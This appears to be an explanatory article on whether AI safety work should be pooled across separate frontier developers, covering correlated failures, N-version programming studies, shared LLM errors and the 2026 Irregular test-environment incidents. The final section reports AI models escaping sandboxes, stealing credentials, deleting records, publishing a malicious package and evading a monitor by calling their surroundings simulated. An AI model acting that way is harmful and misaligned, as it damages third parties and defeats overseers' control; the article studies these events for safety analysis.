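# Pooling AI Safety Work While Keeping AI Developers Separate

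## What can be pooled, and what separate developers add

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Each does its own safety work. Its staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also train the models to refuse harmful requests, search for prompts that get around the refusals, and protect the models' weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a model without safeguards. These tasks differ little between companies. Companies often keep the results private, partly because publishing a weakness helps attackers and partly because a good method is worth money.

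Pooling means doing safety work once, or sharing its results, for several developers that remain separate companies. Full consolidation goes further by merging frontier development into one project with one management and one safety process. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes one version, in which the United States government takes direct control of all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area). She suggests this might not require nationalising any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the government might be able to tie up the computing power that a rival training run would need, although people dispute whether this is feasible.

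Under full separation, the opposite end of the range, each developer does all its own safety work and knows only what the others choose to publish about theirs. Several designs lie in between.

- Information sharing: developers tell each other about weaknesses, attacks and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.
- Joint evaluation: an organisation other than the developer tests a model, alone or with the developer's staff, and the parties share the results.
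- Secondment: one organisation lends an employee to another for a limited time.
- Embedded evaluators: outside assessors work inside a developer with continuing, employee-like access.
- Research consortium: several companies pay for a common programme of research and all use what comes out of it.
- Public safety laboratory: a publicly funded body does safety testing or research for several developers and owns none of them.
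- Common standards body: one organisation writes the tests or requirements that all the developers follow.

### What pooling could save

The clearest argument for pooling is that it avoids duplicate work. If five developers each write a test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, each needs biologists, secure facilities and months of work, and the fifth test probably adds much less than the first. If all five used one good test, four teams would be free to look at other dangers.

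A second argument for pooling is that developers can learn from each other's failures. A developer that finds a prompt which defeats its safeguards has reason to suspect that the same prompt works on its competitors' models. Warning them takes little effort, and without the warning, each competitor may learn of the weakness only through an incident of its own. Reports of near misses are especially useful, because near misses do no damage and leave no public trace, so outsiders cannot learn from them unless somebody reports them.

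Developers could also pool scarce experts and computing power. Few people know both how large models behave and how a weapons programme or a network intrusion works, and safety tests need the same kind of chips that developers want for training. A shared team could examine several developers' models in turn, and a shared computing facility could run tests that no single company would pay for.

All of these gains come from making each check better or cheaper, but overlapping work also has some value. When two teams build the same test separately and get different answers, both learn that at least one of them has made a mistake, a signal they wouldn't get from a single shared test.

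### What separation adds

That signal depends on the two teams making mistakes for different reasons. An independent check is a review whose mistakes have different causes from those in the work reviewed. Correlated error is the tendency of several developers or checkers to make or miss the same mistake. It can persist among companies that have separate owners and never communicate with each other.

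Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem in machinery with backup parts. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* defines a common-cause failure as several failures with one shared cause. Such a failure can cancel the benefit of having backups. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, divides it into a failure cause and a coupling factor that carries the cause to several components. In AI safety work, the cause might be a gap in a set of test questions, and the coupling factor might be that three developers all bought the same set. Shared contractors, shared training methods and staff who learned the trade in the same few places could also couple developers.

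Separate companies can weaken this coupling by choosing different methods, so that a flaw in one does not undermine the others. They also give outsiders a second opinion from people who do not report to the same management. And they have a commercial motive to find faults in a rival's product, which a colleague at the same company may lack.

The methods may differ less than they seem to. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI system supplies the ratings. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged that the second and third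 might fail under the same six conditions, and the first under five of those six, the exception being collusion between AI systems. All three might fail if a model learns early in training to pretend to be well behaved, or if judging an answer turns out to be no easier than producing it.

Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument, not experiment, and call their analysis exploratory. If they are roughly right, two developers that both rely on these techniques differ less than their separate ownership suggests. Experiments in which separately built systems failed together support the same conclusion, as do the 2026 incidents that involved four developers and one test contractor.

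### The argument over a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the fullest comparison of one project with several. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note and find it very unclear whether consolidation would do good or harm. They tentatively guess it would do harm, mainly by concentrating power. Several of their arguments apply directly to safety work.

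The main argument for a single project is that it could reduce racing. Competing developers have an incentive to move fast, which may lead them to neglect safety or keep going when they should slow down. A single project would have no Western competitor to beat. It would also have fewer security systems to defend, and more money and government help to defend them.

Hadshar and Davidson think each of these benefits could be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation can restrain racing between companies without merging them. China might respond to a merged American project by speeding up, which would bring back the pressure to hurry. A single project would also be a more tempting target for theft, and a very large one could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

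One argument against a single project is that competitors do things that improve safety, sometimes without meaning to. Rivals have reason to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research so that they look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. If the rivals merged, fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. Forethought gives the example of secret loyalties, which are hidden biases that make an AI system serve a small group. With fewer independent experts, that group could more easily install them unnoticed.

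This part of the argument depends on a "race to the top" in safety, and there is little evidence of one. In a comment on the note on the forum LessWrong, Aaron Scher wrote that he had seen no such race over the preceding year. In his view, companies had shared little safety research relevant to their products, and most of what they published had no direct application. This is one observer's impression, but an incentive to compete on safety does not guarantee that companies will do so.

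Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether consolidation is wise, proposes several ways a single project might keep some of the benefits of separation. Each line of safety research would have its own team, because nobody yet knows which will work. A risk-monitoring group, separate from the people who manage the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Internal auditors would examine the project's risk management, and staff who disagreed could use a protected channel to raise concerns anonymously through a representative.

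Such measures would probably catch some errors, but the teams would still share an employer, a budget, a deadline and the same models, each of which is a possible coupling factor. Forethought adds the political difficulty that checks inside a single project are a matter of policy, so its leaders can withdraw them more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

Hadshar and Davidson also sketch two mixed designs. In one, a central project does only the safety testing and the initial, most expensive stage of training, then gives several private companies access to models close to the frontier, which they adapt and sell. In the other, developers stay separate but need a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable system. The first design shares far more than the second, so a flaw in the central model or its safety tests would affect every company that builds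 on that model. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

### When checks back each other up

Safety measures can reduce risk far more when they fail independently. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety measures, each with a 10% chance of failing, where disaster occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the measures always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with a single measure.

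Real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. Engineers use a standard measure of where, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from events that make the whole group fail. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) traces the beta factor to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics.

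The same idea carries over to people or organisations checking an AI model. Let the miss rate, p, be the probability that one checker fails to notice a given danger. Let the common-cause share, β, be the fraction of its misses that come from a cause shared with all the other checkers. All n checkers can then miss the danger in two ways. The shared cause may strike, with probability βp. Or each checker may fail for reasons of its own, with probability (1 − β)p apiece, and so ((1 − β)p)ⁿ for all of them. Adding the two gives

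P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The sum double-counts the rare cases in which both things happen, but this makes almost no difference when the probabilities are small. The table applies the formula to three checkers, using illustrative inputs rather than measurements of any developer.

| Situation | p | β | Chance that all three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checkers, no shared cause | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 |
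| Separate checkers, some shared cause | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0.0107 |
| Pooled work: each checker twice as good, half of misses shared | 0.05 | 0.5 | about 0.025 |
| Pooled work at the break-even point | 0.0215 | 0.5 | about 0.0107 |

The first two rows differ only in β, and joint failure is more than ten times as likely when one miss in ten comes from a shared cause. Adding checkers does not fix this, because the shared cause makes them all miss the same danger. With p and β both at 0.1, two checkers together miss about 1.8% of dangers, three miss 1.07% and four miss 1.01%, and no number of checkers can bring the figure below 1%.

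In the third row, pooling halves each checker's miss rate, as its advocates hope, but the checkers now share tools and assumptions, which raises β to 0.5. The chance that all three miss a danger more than doubles, from about 1.1% in the second row to 2.5%. With β at 0.5, pooling would have to cut each checker's miss rate by nearly four fifths, from 10% to about 2.15%, to match the second row.

The result depends heavily on how far β rises. If pooling halves the miss rate and β stays below about 0.21, the pooled checkers miss fewer dangers than the separate ones. At β = 1 the three checkers act as one, as in a single project with a single safety process. That one checker would do worse than the three separate ones if it missed more than about one danger in a hundred.

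Lagos and Ávila give 1% to 10% as the usual range for well-designed backup equipment, with higher values when components share their environment, design or maintenance. They treat 20% as a case of poor separation and 50% as a stress test. These figures are for hardware, and the value for AI safety teams that use similar methods on similar models could easily be above 10%.

The formula also simplifies by assuming that every shared cause makes all the checkers fail, whereas a real one may affect only two out of three. Lagos and Ávila show that this can make a large difference. They calibrated six models of common-cause failure so that all agreed on every pair of components. In systems of 30 components with a pairwise β of 50%, the average number that failed together at the first failure still ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. So even if we had a good measurement of how often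 two developers miss the same danger, we would not know how often six of them do.

### When each developer is a hazard of its own

The table assumes that harm requires every checker to fail, but for some dangers one failure is enough. If any one developer could release a system that harmed everyone, or let thieves take its weights, the others' careful work might not help.

Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of such a failure. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If they are fully correlated, so that all three fail or none does, the chance is 10%. If one failure does as much harm as three, correlation makes the world safer in this example.

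If three developers each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, there is a 27.1% chance that at least one fails and a 0.1% chance that all do. If their failures are fully correlated, both chances are 10%. The expected number of failures is 0.3 in either case, but correlation concentrates them into fewer, larger events. This is bad when the developers act as backups for each other, because all the backups are more likely to fail together, but good when each developer is a separate source of danger, because there are fewer occasions on which anything goes wrong.

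Scher makes the second case against having many projects. He compares building an AGI system to drawing a ball from an urn that holds aligned systems, which act as their makers intend, and misaligned ones, which do not. Each additional project means more draws. He also believes that a misaligned system would do more harm than an aligned one could undo, because destroying or coercing people is easier than protecting them. He therefore advises drawing rarely, inspecting each ball carefully, and using any aligned system to improve the mix before drawing again. On his account, racing puts more misaligned systems in the urn, but the extra draws would add risk even if nobody raced. He gives 5% as an example of a risk to run as seldom as possible. If each project independently carried that risk, the total risk would be 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

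He applies the same reasoning to theft, using figures he says are invented. An attacker might have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If there were three projects with different defences, the attacker would have to divide its effort, and its chance might fall to 33% for each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds would rise to about 70%.

Critics can reasonably question two premises of the urn argument. The first is that good draws cannot make up for bad ones. A developer that found a workable alignment method could share it or use its own aligned systems to expose problems in other systems, and several developers would make more attempts to find one than a single developer would. Scher grants that this is plausible but thinks it unlikely without central control, since sharing the method would give competitors valuable intellectual property. The second premise is that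 the draws are at least partly independent. If all developers train their models in much the same way, another developer adds less risk than the 27.1% figure implies, but is also less useful as a second opinion.

Each frontier developer is a hazard to everyone and a potential check on the others, so the effect of pooling depends on which work is pooled. Suppose three developers adopt the same improved defence against the theft of weights, and it halves each one's risk from 10% to 5%. The chance of at least one theft falls from 27.1% to about 14% if their failures remain independent, and to 5% if the shared defence makes them fail together. But if three evaluators, each meant to catch what the others overlook, adopt the same improved test, they all share any gap in it. Even in the first example, failing together has a downside if the harm grows with each theft, or if developers whose systems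 were still secure would have helped to contain the damage.

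## Do systems built separately fail separately? The experiments

Pooling can only take away independence that developers already have. If rival companies would make the same mistakes anyway, they lose little independence by sharing their work, and a check by one company on another would catch few of those mistakes. The closest evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. Software engineers had many people write the same program separately and counted how often the programs failed together. More recently, researchers compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models on the same questions.

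### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate people write several versions of a program from the same specification to make the software more reliable. The versions all run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers had used two-version systems in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. Reliability estimates for such systems were based on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

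*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The experimenters then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

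The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including 704 on which at least three failed and two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, joint failures would have occurred on only about 126 inputs.

To rule out chance, Knight and Leveson compared the observed count with the count expected under independence. The observed count was 100.5 standard deviations higher, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

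Being taught together does not seem to explain the result, because the faults shared by several programs all appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees.

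About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One possible reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and the programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts had caused them trouble. Another is that compilers and routine tests catch one-off slips but miss the misconceptions that people share. If the same happens in AI safety, more testing will leave each developer with fewer mistakes, but its competitors will share a larger fraction of them.

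Having several versions still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 0.004%, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the groups of three would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, a more than 600-fold improvement.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics considered the student programmers' methods casual, the program too small and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. They also had a competing result from a UCLA experiment with six versions of a flight-control program. Among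 the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. A voting system compares outputs, so the relevant question is whether programs fail on the same input. Different faults can cause this, and *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) models how. Programs that share an identical fault may also rarely fail together. The mistake about cosines made each of the four affected programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail together on only eight inputs.

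They also argued that the UCLA programs had little room to differ. The 64-page specification for those programs prescribed many of the algorithms, whereas their own specification stated only what the program had to do. This matters for pooling because a detailed common standard can make separate teams produce nearly the same thing.

The complaint about testing is stronger. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not be enough for software on which lives depend. However, a later experiment led by NASA, the American space agency, reached the same conclusion as theirs, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the results. Knight and John Kelly, one of his critics, both co-wrote it, so the finding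 did not come from only one side of the dispute.

All of these experiments used students and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they studied. The effect could be much larger or smaller for a frontier AI system.

### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even if their writers never communicate. Among everyone who might write the program, let θ(x) be the fraction whose version would fail on input x. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on x, so θ measures how hard each input is.

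The average of θ over all inputs is p, the chance that a random version fails on a random input. Now choose two versions separately and give both the same input. Their chance of both failing on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from input to input. Independence would give p² alone. The variance is therefore the extra risk of joint failure, and it disappears only if every input is equally hard.

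Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But they land tails together 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the same condition affects both coins.

The difference becomes much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on those half the time and never on the rest. A single version then fails with probability p = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher.

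| Number of versions | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail in this example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.000000125 | 0.00125 | 10,000 |

Each extra version only halves the chance that all of them fail, because once one version has failed, the input must be a hard one, and the next version has a 50% chance of failing too. The common-cause formula in the previous section assumed a shared event that defeats every checker. Here there is no such event, and the versions need not share any tools, staff or information.

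Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case in which the average version fails on about two inputs in 10,000 and the system takes a majority vote. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty they assumed, it took 17. They had little data on how difficulty varies in practice, so these numbers are only illustrative.

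Majority voting can even do harm. If more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. Similarly, if most AI developers share a mistaken belief about a danger, asking more of them will make the mistake look better supported.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions written with different methods and finds that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure. Suppose versions written with methods A and B fail on input x with probabilities θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). The chance that an A version and a B version both fail is then p_A × p_B plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often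 than independence would predict. In the worked example, if each method had its own 1% of hard inputs, with no overlap, the two versions would never fail together.

In this model, separate ownership alone makes two systems no less likely to fail together. Two companies with the same training methods are like two programmers drawn from the same population, and their systems will tend to have trouble with the same cases. Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques suggests that current developers may be close to that situation.

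### Mistakes that language models share

Language models have made it easier to produce extra versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers and to produce training data for them. In both cases, a second model adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

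Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

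Each Helm question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time. The actual average was 60%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more, but on Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic contributed to agreement. Their estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree about 60% of the time. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement would rise to about 74%. Coming from the same company would add only about two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the two effects were similar, at five points for accuracy and nearly seven for a shared company.

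It can be hard for outsiders to judge whether two models are independent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer both got the same 22% or so of the questions wrong, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

They also simulated employers that use language models to choose job applicants, which is closer to several checkers all missing the same thing. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose independently, all of them would reject a given applicant with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the employers used different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. If all the employers had used one model and ranked applicants identically, 75% would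 have got no interview, so using different models removed much of the overlap.

A second simulation, in which each employer could hire only one person, somewhat supported the case for pooling. Employers did best at hiring the strongest applicants when each used a recent model from a different company. These models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Among the arrangements that used language models, results were worst when every employer used the same randomly chosen model.

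Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent. In simplified form,

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%.

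Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers, so that a company's reuse of its own models would not distort the result. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing the underlying architecture might do little to restore diversity.

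Similarity also affected how models judged each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. In one case, a large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model, made by Meta, 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A developer that uses another company's model as an independent judge may therefore get less independence than it expects.

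### From exam questions to safety failures

These studies are good evidence that models from different companies share many mistakes, but they do not measure how often the companies' safety measures would fail together. Kim and colleagues' main measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often both are wrong. Two models could fail together only as often as they would if their errors were independent, and still choose the same wrong answer every time. CAPA does reflect how often errors overlap, but it still concerns questions with fixed options and a known correct answer.

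Safety failures could be less correlated than exam mistakes. A model might help with a harmful request because somebody has disguised it, or hide a dangerous ability during a test. Such behaviour depends partly on safety training, which may differ between companies even if their models know much the same facts.

There are also reasons to expect more shared failures than the leaderboards show. The leaderboards use a fixed set of questions, whereas attackers search for the inputs most likely to work. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these are inputs where θ is high, which are also the most likely to defeat several models. Safety methods can also be more alike than they look. Goel and colleagues cite unlearning, a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to training the model to refuse harmful requests, but later researchers found that the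 two had much the same effect.

The models in both studies are also old. The newest ones in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation date from late 2024, and much more capable systems have since replaced them. If the link between capability and similarity has held, today's frontier models share more of their mistakes than those models did, but the older data cannot show whether it has.

### When sharing results misleads everyone

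Programs and models can fail together even when their makers have no contact. Communication can add to the problem by leading separate researchers to the same wrong conclusion. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers deciding whether a new treatment is better than an established one. Their initial estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

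Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests give mildly discouraging results. In Zollman's example, each test has a 40% chance of doing so, so the chance of two such results is 16%. If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again and the mistake becomes permanent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56% and she would have kept testing it.

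Zollman then simulated larger groups on a computer. In some, everyone saw everyone else's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and saw only the results of their two neighbours. The rings reached the truth more often but took longer. When he tried every pattern of connections among up to six researchers, he again found that less connected groups were generally more reliable but slower. A run of bad luck affected only part of a sparse network, so somebody usually kept testing the better option. In a 2010 follow-up, he found that groups also benefited when their members began with strong opinions that were hard to shift, because this too made different views last longer.

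*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions. Zollman had assumed that the established option succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, raising the better option's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points. At 52.5% the advantage disappeared.

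Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected group reached the truth 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Limiting communication helped most when there were few researchers, little data per round and two options of nearly equal quality.

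Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that people should worry less about communication misleading real scientific communities. They note, however, that two experiments with human subjects found some evidence of a similar effect. In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, they more bluntly called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation".

AI safety may fall within the narrow range where the effect appears. There are only a few frontier developers, serious failures are rare, and it can be hard to tell whether one safety method is slightly better than another. If one developer published discouraging early results about a promising method, all the others might drop it before anyone had tested it properly. This danger is much smaller when a developer warns the others about a prompt that defeats its safeguards, because they can try the prompt on their own models straight away.

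In some related models, groups do better when all their members communicate with each other. Rosenstock and colleagues describe one in which researchers often try the option they currently think is worse. In another, some members are biased and try to persuade everyone else of their view. The second model is relevant to companies that profit when people believe their products are safe.

Instead of withholding data, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend keeping some researchers on the less popular option and requiring more evidence before anyone abandons it. AI developers could likewise share all their results and agree that at least one of them will keep working on each plausible safety method until the evidence against it is strong.

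## One test contractor and four developers: the Irregular incidents of 2026

An accident in 2026 at Irregular, a testing start-up based in Tel Aviv, gives more direct evidence about shared safety work than exam questions can. Irregular built simulated computer networks to measure the hacking ability of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Some of these networks had a live internet connection that the developers did not know about, and models from all four companies broke into the systems of real organisations.

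### How the tests worked

Developers use such tests before releasing a model to learn how much it could help a real attacker. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models run without the filters that normally block hacking, because the aim is to measure what the underlying model can do. Running models without these filters is safe only if the simulated network is sealed.

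*Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's own 14 August account, highlights a scenario in which the model has to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get sensitive data from a company database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and told the models where to find it on the simulated network, but the name happened to match a real internet domain. With the internet connection open, a model could find the real site, mistake it for the target and attack it.

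Irregular puts the rate of incidents below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, often within 48 to 72 hours. Even a rate this low matters at that volume, because if 1 run in 10,000 led to an intrusion, independently of the others, a batch of 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one.

### What the models did

The earliest known intrusion took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of a SecurityWeek report, the model gained administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and read personal information.

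Anthropic had three more incidents, the earliest of them in April:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fuller account in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install code written in Python. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
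- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, in The Business Times, reports that one of them had the same name as the fictional target. Gemini reached the other two after searching the web for that name. Google says the model stopped in all three cases. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, it took no information.

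OpenAI (2026) did not give a date or model name for its case. The model attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published, Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, but its audit was still under way.

Meta said only that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the model also changed the company's internal system.

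### How the fault came to light

The discovery began with a different accident, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had isolated the environment except for a channel for installing software. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out, then went into Hugging Face's live systems to get the solutions to the test. According to an SC Media commentary on testing contracts, Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions by the AI agents. Outside investigators later examined the breach in detail. Irregular had no part in this breach, and its own networks had no barrier for models to break through.

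The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests for similar escapes. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The next day it identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. On 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

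Irregular then warned its other customers. It told OpenAI on 29 July, and says that it informed all the affected developers in late July. The public heard more slowly:

- On 30 July, Anthropic published its account and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.
- On 4 August, OpenAI published its report, which also covered a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had switched on internet access deliberately.
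- On 5 August, Meta confirmed its case. The Information had reported it earlier that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.
- On 14 August, Irregular published its own account.
- On 18 September, Google confirmed its case after a report in the Wall Street Journal.

There had been hints that Google was involved. In early August, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Google confirmed its involvement about seven weeks after Irregular says it warned the developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*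 (2026), Google told the three companies what had happened but thought a public announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended.

In August, Anthropic staff found a set of runs with internet access that the company's first review had missed, and one of those runs contained the January intrusion. They came across the runs while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and was preparing to investigate the incidents.

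Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring, but Anthropic used its own model to judge its own models' transcripts, and those judgments can be wrong. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, but Anthropic already knew about that incident, so finding it is weak evidence that the search would catch an unknown case of the same kind.

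### One fault or several?

Irregular says all the disclosures trace back to one issue in a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". The developers' accounts support only part of this claim. In every case, a model reached the internet from an environment that Irregular had built and that the developer believed was closed. But Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios, and the matching company name explains only some of the intrusions.

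| Developer and model | Date in 2026 | Did the matching name play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | No |
| Anthropic, research model | April or later | No |
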